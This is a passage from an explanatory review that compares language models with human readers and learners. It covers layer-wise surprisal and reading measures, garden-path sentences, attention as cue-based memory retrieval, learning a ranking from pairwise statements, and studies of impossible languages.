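The best layers also depended on the measure. Early layers better predicted how long people looked at a word (typically around 200 milliseconds) and how long they took in self-paced reading. Later layers were better for the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears, and for times in the Maze task, in which people build a sentence by repeatedly choosing which of two words can come next. The table shows how much surprisal improved the predictions, with layers grouped into fifths. The first two rows use the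 same stories, and the last two use the same brain recordings but different lenses.

| Human measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Maze | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, logit lens | 57.5 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 32.3 |
| N400, tuned lens | 11.3 | 6.1 | 16.2 | 29.5 | 37.1 |

The last two rows are a reason for caution about concluding that a model's layers follow the stages of human reading. In these recordings, the best layers are the earliest with one lens and the latest with the other. The tuned lens was available for only 14 of the models, which may explain part of the difference. The match between layers and reading stages held in most of the other datasets with both lenses, but Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm it for some further measures, including the time people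 spend on a word when they return to it. In a comparison across 13 languages, the best layers were also later than in the main results.

They also suggest that later layers may predict Maze times better because both depend heavily on context, whether or not people go through similar stages in the same order. Surprisal from early layers resembles that of a simple model that sees only the previous word, while surprisal from later layers resembles that of a large model that uses the whole passage. The Maze task makes people use more of the context than ordinary reading does, because they have to work out which word fits.

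*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) reports that earlier layers better predict ordinary reading and later layers better predict the difficulty of sentences with complicated grammar, which fits this explanation. The most direct evidence for an order in time comes from a dataset of eye movements and brain activity recorded simultaneously in the same readers. The layers that best predicted gaze were again earlier than those that best predicted the N400, but surprisal improved the N400 predictions very little. The layer results are clearer evidence that models and people are similarly sensitive to context than that they share a sequence of steps.

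### Garden-path sentences

Surprisal does much worse with garden-path sentences, which mislead the reader. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most people first assume that the girl is feeding the lamb. The word "was" doesn't fit that reading, so they have to work out that somebody fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, so researchers can compare reading times for the same words in the two versions.

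*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses data from an experiment with 2,000 participants. In sentences of this type, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the two words after it when the sentence was ambiguous. GPT-2's surprisal for those words was about 4 bits higher. If each bit adds 2 milliseconds of reading time, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too short. Predicting a 300-millisecond delay at this rate would take a difference of 150 bits, which means GPT-2 would have to find the three words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the ambiguous sentence than in the unambiguous one.

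#### Keeping fewer interpretations in mind

Models might find these sentences too easy because they can keep more interpretations available than people can. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", a model gives the feeding interpretation a probability of 0.9 and the correct one 0.1. If "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the first and 0.2 under the second, its overall probability is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

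or about 5.6 bits. If the model had dropped the correct interpretation, the probability would be 0.001, or about 10 bits. Forgetting it therefore adds about 4.4 bits to the surprisal of "was".

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this idea with models that build explicit grammatical structures as they predict words. They varied the number of structures a model could keep at once from 1 to 1,000. Limits of about 2 to 10 produced larger garden-path effects than higher limits did, but the effects were still far too small. This was true even when the researchers made the models keep only the mistaken interpretation. These models assign too high a probability to "was", even when it makes the sentence ungrammatical under their analysis.

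A fixed limit on the number of interpretations also fails because no single limit gave the best results for both kinds of sentence. On ordinary sentences, the models predicted reading times better when they could keep more interpretations.

#### Do people take an extra step?

Timkey and colleagues think the missing time may come from reanalysis, in which a reader notices that the sentence no longer makes sense and goes back to repair it. An earlier study of eye movements provides some support. Surprisal could account for the garden-path delay on trials when people didn't reread, but it greatly underestimated how often the sentences would make them reread.

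This would be a difference between human reading and the single prediction step that surprisal measures. Surprisal can still help explain when people have difficulty, because models assign lower probabilities to the misleading sentences. A forward pass might also contain reanalysis that doesn't affect the next word's probability, so the result doesn't rule out every similar process inside a model.

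*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned language models to make their surprisal match human reading times on garden-path sentences. The models then predicted the slowdown on garden-path sentences they hadn't been trained on, and predicted ordinary reading times better than before, without losing their general abilities. Some set of word probabilities can therefore account for both kinds of reading, which is a reason to be careful about inferring reanalysis from the slowdown.

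This doesn't show that people use those probabilities. If readers spend time on reanalysis, training a model to match their reading times could build that extra time into its surprisal values. The model would then be like the program in Pylyshyn's example, which prints an accurate response time without going through the steps that produced it. The study itself raises the question of what evidence could refute surprisal theory if researchers can adjust the model until it fits.

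### When people and models misunderstand the same sentence

Reading times show where people have difficulty, but not what they end up believing. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, asked people and models questions about the same garden-path sentences. One was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" The researchers counted "no" as correct, because the sentence doesn't say what he hunted.

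People saw the words one at a time and answered only 37% of the harder questions correctly across all versions of the sentences. They answered 95% of the simple questions correctly, such as whether the deer ran into the woods. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% on the harder questions.

The researchers changed the sentences to find out what caused the mistakes. Both people and most models did better when the sentence began with "The deer ran into the woods", which removes the misleading structure. They also did better when "the child" replaced "the deer" after "hunted", and when the verb made sense without an object, as "washed" does in "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly". Larger models were more similar to people in which individual items they had difficulty with.

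Much of this similarity probably comes from knowledge about the world. People's answers depended more on how likely the man was to hunt the thing mentioned than on the order of the clauses. Many people also wrongly answered "yes" to the version without a garden path, which had no misleading structure to reanalyse. A person and a model could both infer that a man who hunts near a deer is hunting the deer, even if they analyse the grammar differently.

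Still, sentence structure had a separate effect. When the researchers asked models to split each sentence into two, nearly all the models were over 90% accurate on the ordinary versions and less accurate on the garden-path ones. The models had access to the whole sentence and no time limit, so their mistakes can't come from the pressures people face when words disappear from a screen. Similar errors in these conditions are good evidence that people and models share a source of difficulty, but only weak evidence that they process the sentences in the same way.

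#### Different kinds of difficult sentence

The same researchers widened the comparison in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), with 31 models and seven kinds of sentence. Four of the kinds were garden paths, and another puts clauses inside one another, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven kinds. Users can't turn off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5, so the researchers compared low and high reasoning effort.

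| Kind of sentence | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran…" | 13 | 32 | 87 |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off" | 30 | 45 | 92 |
| Clauses inside clauses | 32 | 98 | 98 |
| Two similar nouns | 37 | 100 | 99 |

People found all of these sentence types hard, but GPT-5 at low effort had serious trouble only with the garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested clauses and similar nouns strain people's working memory, which is much more limited than a model's. Garden paths require a reader to give up a mistaken interpretation, and a larger memory doesn't necessarily help with that. They call this explanation a conjecture that needs further testing.

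GPT-5's improvement at high effort fits the conjecture, because written reasoning lets a model return to the sentence and reconsider its first interpretation, which is at least loosely like a person rereading. But reasoning often made smaller models worse at garden-path sentences, and we can't tell from a higher score what GPT-5 did with the extra steps. The difference on nested clauses is a clearer result, since people and GPT-5 apparently have different memory limits on the same task.

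### Attention and working memory

Retrieving earlier words may be the process that people and models are most likely to share. When a reader reaches "was complaining" in "the resident who said that the warehouse was dangerous was complaining", they have to remember who the subject is. According to cue-based retrieval theory, the verb provides cues, such as "subject" and "able to complain", and the reader's memory compares them with all the earlier words at once. "Warehouse" is also a subject, of "was dangerous", so it partly matches the cues and interferes with retrieving "resident". People read "was complaining" more slowly in sentences like this than in ones where the resident lives near a dangerous warehouse and "warehouse" isn't a subject.

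A transformer's attention works in a similar way. For each token, the model computes a query, which works like a set of cues, and compares it with a key for each earlier token. The better the match, the more weight the model gives to that token's value, a list of numbers that it passes on. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) connects both systems to an older principle of human memory, that people remember something more easily when the available cues overlap with what they originally stored.

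Suppose that a query contains one number for "subject" and one for "able to complain", both set to 1. The resident's key is (1, 1). The warehouse's key is (1, 0) if it is a subject and (0, 0) if it isn't. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives the resident a score of 2 and the warehouse a score of 1 or 0. The model converts scores into weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

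| | Weight on "resident" | Weight on "warehouse" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse is not a subject | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Warehouse is a subject | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention. Ryu and Lewis (2022), in *Using Transformer Language Models to Integrate Surprisal, Entropy, and Working Memory Retrieval*, calculated it for each word from a transformer's attention weights. It followed the pattern of interference that cue-based retrieval theory predicts, and it helped to predict reading times independently of surprisal. They developed the idea into a theory of sentence processing in a 2025 article, *Memory for prediction*. This is the work on memory that Futrell and Mahowald cite against Resnik in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*

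The similarity between attention and cue matching is better evidence of a shared process than most of the other comparisons, because it concerns a particular operation. Well before transformers existed, psychologists proposed that people retrieve words by matching cues. Researchers can see in a model's program that attention performs this kind of comparison, but cue matching in people is still a theory, inferred mainly from patterns of interference. Attention entropy could also predict reading times even if readers use a different process, because it rises whenever a sentence contains similar words.

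Language models and people also differ considerably in how much they retrieve. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) points out that GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each of which makes its own comparison. If each comparison counts as a retrieval, the model performs 144 at every word. One head might match grammatical cues while another matches meaning, so a word that interferes with one need not interfere with the other. Ryu and Lewis had earlier dealt with this by analysing a few heads that followed relationships such as the one between a verb and its subject. The 2023 paper's model instead has a single head, which must use all the cues in one retrieval.

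People may also search through something more structured than a list of words. *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025) compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention also covers the grammatical structure of the sentence. Attention in the second model better predicted self-paced reading times, but each model explained some variation that the other did not. The researchers conclude that people use two kinds of memory representation, one for the sequence of words and one for the grammar, and retrieve from both through a process like attention. If so, an ordinary transformer could retrieve information in the same way as people but from different representations.

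## Do language models learn as people do?

Even if a person and a trained model retrieved words in the same way, they could have learned to do so very differently. Comparing how they learn means choosing which kind of learning in a model to set against which kind in people. These are the closest matches:

| Learning in a model | Nearest human counterpart | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Growing up with a language | Models read far more text and have little other experience |
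| Fine-tuning | Practice or study | Models often need more repetitions and generalise less |
| In-context learning | Using instructions or examples just seen | Models can consult the whole prompt but keep nothing afterwards |

Whether language models learn faster than people can depend on how the models are taught. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) found that the models they tested needed about a fifth as many repetitions as people to learn some facts from a prompt, but more than three times as many as people to learn them through fine-tuning.

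Pretraining is the hardest part of training to match with anything human. Some people compare it with evolution rather than childhood, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped, while a new model starts with random weights. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which is about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits for each of about 3 billion base pairs. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Pretraining probably corresponds partly to evolution and partly to childhood.

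### Learning a ranking from pairs

Han and McClelland had people and models learn an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. One version was

Lincoln > Einstein > Roosevelt > Presley > Kennedy.

Learners judged whether statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as "Lincoln is better than Einstein", were true or false. They never saw the whole ranking. Each of the four neighbouring pairs appeared in one "better" and one "worse" statement, always with the same person first, for eight statements in total. The test covered all ten possible pairs in both orders, so it included reversed statements ("Einstein is worse than Lincoln") and transitive ones, which skip at least one person ("Lincoln is better than Roosevelt").

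Seventy-two people went through the eight statements 20 times, with feedback after every answer. Han and McClelland analysed the 54 who were at least 80% accurate by the end and compared them with DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They fine-tuned the models on 75 repetitions of the statements and, in a separate condition, put five repetitions with the answers in the prompt.

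When the statements were in the prompt, the models passed 90% accuracy on them within 2 repetitions. People took about 10 repetitions and fine-tuned models about 35, though the fine-tuning figure depends on training settings such as the size of each change to the weights.

On the test, people averaged 90% when Einstein ranked above Presley, as most of them would expect, and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. They did well on every kind of statement. Fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%, respectively. They got the learned statements right but did no better than chance on the reversed ones. If they got exactly half of the reversed statements right, their averages imply about 81% and 71% on the transitive statements. The models were most accurate when comparing the two ends of the ranking, perhaps because it is enough to learn that Lincoln always ranks higher or that Kennedy always ranks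 lower.

Models with the statements in their prompt did better than fine-tuned ones but still worse than people, even when the models could reason in writing first. Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced models more than people, but the evidence is weak for fine-tuning. Putting Presley above Einstein lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by 6 points and people's by 5, but the human sample was too small to tell whether a drop of that size was real.

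#### People who built the ranking themselves

When asked afterwards, 29 of the 54 people said they had kept an explicit ranking in mind "quite a bit" or "a great deal" while learning, and 37 said so about the test. The others seem to have memorised the statements separately. Those who reported a ranking were about 10 points more accurate, and their advantage was largest on transitive statements. They also took about the same time over every kind of statement, whereas the others slowed down on reversed statements and on those that skipped one or two people.

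These times make sense given what each group had stored. Someone who stored the ranking can compare Lincoln's position with Presley's directly, while someone who stored separate statements has to recall that Lincoln beats Einstein, Einstein beats Roosevelt and Roosevelt beats Presley.

Han and McClelland then gave Llama 3.1 the finished ranking as a single line in its prompt, and it answered almost perfectly. When they gave it only the statements relevant to each question, it was less accurate but still comparable to humans. Its written reasoning was about the same length for every question when it had the ranking, but with separate statements the reasoning got longer the further apart the two people in the question were in the ranking.

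The study needed to compare both representations and processes. Llama used a ranking much as the rankers did, so an experiment that began with a finished ranking would have made the two look alike. But many people, unlike Llama, turned separate statements into a ranking without anyone suggesting it. The two groups of people had learned the same statements but took different steps to answer, and that difference makes sense only if one knows what each group had stored.

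However, the evidence about stored rankings is indirect. For people, it comes from questionnaires, which the response times support, but for fine-tuned models it comes only from their wrong answers. All three models also predate the first widely used reasoning models. A newer model might write out the ranking from statements in its prompt. That could remove the gap for in-context learning, but wouldn't necessarily help a fine-tuned model, whose prompt doesn't contain the statements.

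Han and McClelland suggest that people may combine the two kinds of learning, storing experiences in long-term memory and retrieving a few of them to reason about. In-context learning can't fully explain human learning, because working memory is far too small to hold everything people learn.

### Flexibility and retention

In *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) studied how the two kinds of learning interact in a single network. They use the term "in-weight learning" for learning that changes the network's weights.

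When a simple rule divides things into categories, people learn better if they see all the examples of one category before the other. Mixing the examples works better when the categories depend on several features at once. A common explanation is that people have two separate learning systems, one for rules and one for gradual practice.

Russin and colleagues gave transformers a similar task. Each item had two features, like the length and tilt of a line, and each feature had eight values. In the simple version, one feature decided the category, so short lines might be A and long lines B. In the other, the category depended on both features. In both versions, a new transformer that could learn only by changing its weights did better when examples of A and B were mixed than when they came in blocks. With blocks, learning category B overwrote what it had learned about A, a problem called catastrophic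 forgetting.

They then trained a transformer on 12,000 other categorisation tasks, which taught it to pick up a new rule from examples in its prompt. It learned simple rules better from examples grouped in blocks. On the harder version, in-context learning failed, so the network had to change its weights and did better with mixed examples. A single network therefore reproduced both halves of the human pattern. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning*, Pavlick compares learning from many tasks to playing board games, where the first game takes a while to figure out but by the hundredth, people pick up the rules quickly.

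In a second task, each coloured animal had a place on a five-by-five grid, with the colour giving one coordinate and the animal the other. Learners saw 9 of the 25 combinations and had to place the rest. In an earlier study, 47 of 58 people succeeded after blocked examples, compared with 36 of 60 after mixed ones. The transformer also did better with blocked examples, and so did GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had no special training for the task.

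The small transformer's preference for blocks is weak evidence of a similarity with people, because all of its 12,000 training tasks came in blocks, and Russin and colleagues confirmed that this caused the preference. The result for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 is more interesting because nobody arranged their training to produce it. Russin and colleagues suspect that it arises because people put related examples close together when they write.

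#### Why easy learning can be forgettable

The two kinds of learning also trade off against each other. When a network gives the correct answer a probability p, training pushes up that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the examples in the prompt already raise the probability to 0.99, then 1 − p is 0.01. If they don't help and the probability is only 0.2, then 1 − p is 0.8, and the push is 80 times as strong. Training therefore changes the weights very little when the prompt already lets the network answer correctly, and the network retains little once the prompt is gone.

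Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking the transformer's attention to the examples. The transformer learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but later did better without the examples. Similarly, when people have more to keep in mind, they learn more slowly but remember better afterwards, and their brain activity shows stronger signs of error while they learn.

This is a better match than the preference for blocks, because it follows from how the network learns and fits both people's memory and their brain activity. It doesn't show that brains correct errors by the same method as the network. Deployed language models usually have only half of the trade-off, because their weights stay fixed during a conversation and a hard problem changes them no more than an easy one.

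### Giving people and transformers the same examples

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, varied how often examples repeated. They tested 530 people and many small transformers. On each trial, people saw a ring of seven images and seven numbers around a central image, and had to choose the central image's number. During training, the central image also appeared in the ring, and its number was always three steps clockwise from it. People could therefore memorise each image's number or discover the three-step rule.

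The researchers showed the kth most common image with a frequency proportional to 1/k^α. With α at 0, people saw a different image on each of 150 trials. With α at 4, one image appeared on 139 of the 150. Afterwards, a test with new images showed who had learned the rule, and a test with familiar images but no helpful ring showed who had memorised the numbers. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

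| Training images | People, rule | People, memory | Transformers, rule | Transformers, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different (α = 0) | 86% | 7% | Nearly 100% | About 10% |
| Mostly the same (α = 4) | 17% | 97% | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

People and transformers switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1, and hardly any learned both. When half of the trials used varied images and half repeated ones, in random order, 17 of 50 people and about 31 of 50 transformers learned both.

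The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied images first used the rule better than people who saw the repeated ones first, and remembered the numbers equally well. The transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first.

The experiment gave people and transformers the same mix of examples, but the transformers trained on 640,000 of them (5,000 batches of 128), over 4,000 times as many as a person saw. People also had years of experience with pictures and puzzles, while the transformers started with random weights. Repetition affects what each learns in similar ways, but we can infer little from this about how efficiently they learn it.

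#### Similar steps in a different order

Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also looked at how each group applied the rule. The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The first head attached information about each image to that image's number. The second located the number that carried information about the middle image.

The researchers blurred the screen for human participants and let them move a small clear window with the mouse. People who had trained on varied images found the matching image on 84.5% of trials and the correct number on 82.8%, compared with 43.0% and 32.6% for people who had trained on repeated images.

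People and the transformer both link images to numbers and search for a match, but in the opposite order. People find the matching image first and then count three steps to its number, whereas the transformer links all seven images to their numbers before it searches. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that the algorithms are the same. The algorithms would probably differ by Pylyshyn's test, because the transformer makes all the links at once and a person has to move from place to place.

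### Learning a first language

Studies of pretraining mostly compare it with how children learn a language. The clearest difference is the amount of language. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times the limit in the BabyLM challenge, where researchers try to train good models on fewer than 100 million words. That limit is much closer to what a child hears while growing up. Children also see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak.

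Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think models need so much text because they lack the innate biases that let children learn quickly. They say a recent attempt to build such biases into a model did not make it much more efficient. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald accept that current models learn along a different path from children. They want to find out which parts of language a model can learn from about as much text as a child gets, and estimate that training a small model for such experiments costs about 36 cents in electricity.

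When a model fails to learn as a child does, the cause may be its training objective rather than its data or the network's design. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one gives "Is the boy who smiling is tall?" In a 2018 study, networks trained to turn statements into questions learned a rule based on word order. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* reports that a 2025 study used the same data with a more realistic training objective and got models that followed the sentence's structure.

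The order in which people and models learn things is harder to compare. Children acquire the parts of a language in a fairly stable order across languages. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, say that little is known about the order in which language models do so, partly because nobody has settled what a "younger" model is. It could be one trained on less text or one trained only on simpler text. Young children produce less and simpler language than older ones, and their brains are still growing.

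#### What a model's success says about innate knowledge

If a program with no built-in grammar can learn a language, perhaps children don't need one either. Chemla and Nefdt object that today's models are not neutral learners. By their estimate, laboratories and companies have tried millions of language models and kept the designs that scored best. This selection works somewhat like evolution, so a surviving design may already have biases that suit language. To test the idea, researchers would need to pick learners at random from those with no such biases and see whether they could learn a language from the input children get. Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

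Futrell and Mahowald agree that models have biases, but think these are soft preferences that are useful for many tasks. One example is a preference for information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. They think language models don't settle whether children have innate biases, but do show that such biases needn't be strict rules specific to grammar.

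That seems right about what is possible in principle, but it doesn't show which biases children have, because a learner with weak biases and trillions of words could end up with the same grammar as one with strong biases and far fewer words.

### Languages that people supposedly can't learn

In a 2023 essay in The New York Times, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues argued that programs like ChatGPT learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily as they learn real ones. If so, these programs lack the constraints that, in Chomsky's theory, guide children towards the right grammar.

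Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on BabyLM text altered in various ways. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, trained GPT-2 and larger models on the same kinds of altered text. The table illustrates each change with a simplified example, "She cleans the old red car daily", and shows how much the change raised the models' perplexity compared with ordinary or nearly ordinary English.

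| Change | Result | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentence | daily car red old the cleans she | 1.1% | −0.5% | – |
| Put the verb's ending four words later | she clean the old red car S daily | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Put every other word first | she the red daily cleans old car | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Use one scrambled order for each sentence length | old she daily the car cleans red | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
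| Use a new random order each time | red the she car daily old cleans | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 learned English more efficiently than the altered languages, which contradicts Chomsky's claim as he stated it. Bowers and Mitchell reply that only two of the altered languages were clearly harder and that the model learned several others almost as easily as English. One of those two had random word order, so there was no order to learn. The other had a different scrambled order for each sentence length, so learning it amounts to learning many languages at once. Any learner would find that harder, with or without a human bias.

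Futrell and Mahowald, who worked on the original study, answer that every altered language was harder than English. The GPT-2 column gives both sides some support, since all its numbers are above zero but the one for reversed sentences is only barely so. Reversing a sentence leaves neighbouring words next to each other, so a bias towards locality should not make reversed sentences much harder for a model to learn. Other researchers got a different result in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), where reversal more than doubled GPT-2's final error, though the training runs seem to have been very short.

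The comparison involving the verb's ending may be the most important, because linguists think human grammars don't count words. Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that this comparison has a confound. In the ordinary version, the ending comes straight after the verb, so the two versions differ in distance as well as in counting. A better test would compare a rule that counts words with one that places the ending after a whole phrase, at about the same distance.

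#### Other languages and larger models

Tests beyond English give Chomsky's side more support. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), models usually learned a real language better than its impossible versions, but the results didn't separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones, so a model might learn an impossible version of one language more easily than the real form of another. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also found no stable boundary between real and impossible languages, and its models often did better on the impossible version.

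The larger models in Jia and colleagues' study nearly closed the gap for several languages. The researchers think that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, so they can handle an odd word order as long as they can recover the meaning. But Llama and Qwen had been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text before they were given the altered sentences. They were more like an adult learning a code based on English than a child learning a first language, so the result doesn't show that these languages would be equally easy for a large model to learn from scratch.

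#### Can people learn them?

Researchers also lack good evidence about what people can't learn. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) point out that raising a child with only an impossible language would be deeply unethical. Experiments therefore have to use people who already know a language, and that language may influence what they find easy to learn.

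In one such study, by Musso and colleagues in 2003, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Futrell and Mahowald use this result to argue that learning impossible languages can't disqualify a model, since people may be able to learn them too. But *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* cites the same study among the evidence that possible and impossible languages engage different parts of the brain. People could have learned one as a language and the other as a puzzle. If so, they reached equal scores through different processes, and a model with equal perplexities on the two languages might have done so too.

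Kallini and Potts propose using language models to study which biases make a language learnable, rather than grading the models as pass or fail. For example, researchers could reduce a model's memory for earlier words and check whether it then separates possible from impossible languages more clearly. They would still have to explain how the model's memory relates to a person's before drawing conclusions about people.

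### Learning by copying people

In his 2025 essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Sergey Levine, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggests that language models may gain humanlike abilities by copying the results of human thought. People observe the world, think about it and write down the results, which models then learn to copy. Levine describes this as an "incredibly indirect process" for scanning human brains and building a crude copy of how they think. If he is right, a model that gains humanlike abilities from a simple learning algorithm would not show that the mind learns by a similar one.

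On this view, models could represent the world as people do without learning about it as people do. The same would be true of Resnik's aliens, who learned language by reading nearly everything ever written. Convergence between models and people would then be less surprising than Huh and colleagues suggest, because the models had learned from people.

Levine's main evidence is that models trained to predict video have not matched the success of language models, although video contains much information about the physical world. This fits the copying explanation. Another possible explanation is that a video model has to predict details such as the movement of leaves and shadows, while sentences already omit most of what doesn't matter. Levine could reply that human minds chose what to omit.

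The experiments on learning support the argument only in part. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield trained their transformers on random lists of numbers, with no human writing. Repetition and variety still affected the transformers much as they affected people, so copying can't explain that similarity. A more likely reason is that memorising works well when the same few items keep coming back, and a rule works better otherwise.

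GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 learn better from examples grouped in blocks. They could have copied this pattern from human text, if people tend to write that way. But Russin and colleagues' small transformer acquired the same tendency from artificial tasks, so training examples in a suitable order are enough to produce it, even if no person wrote them.

Han and McClelland's results fit Levine's argument better. Their models could use a ranking, and must have read many rankings, but didn't build one from the facts they were learning. People publish rankings far more often than they describe how they memorised something, so a model that copies writing would learn more about rankings than about how people learn them. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning is bad at building rankings, whatever text a model has read. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

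Learning to write what people write also doesn't guarantee learning to think as they do. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, it gets the sum right and says it used the method taught in school, but it actually uses a different one. Levine's crude copy may therefore reproduce people's conclusions more faithfully than how they reach them. Some abilities may not be copied at all, since developers also reward models for solving problems correctly, whether or not anyone has written down a similar solution.

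Language is a difficult case for the argument because children also learn it from other people, hearing sentences that adults have already made grammatical, just as a model reads them. A shared grammar could therefore come from copying in both cases, even though a child needs far fewer words and can connect them with things and people. Researchers could test for the effects of copying by training the same network separately on human text and on artificial data with similar statistics. If the network resembled people only after training on human text, copying would be a good explanation for the resemblance.
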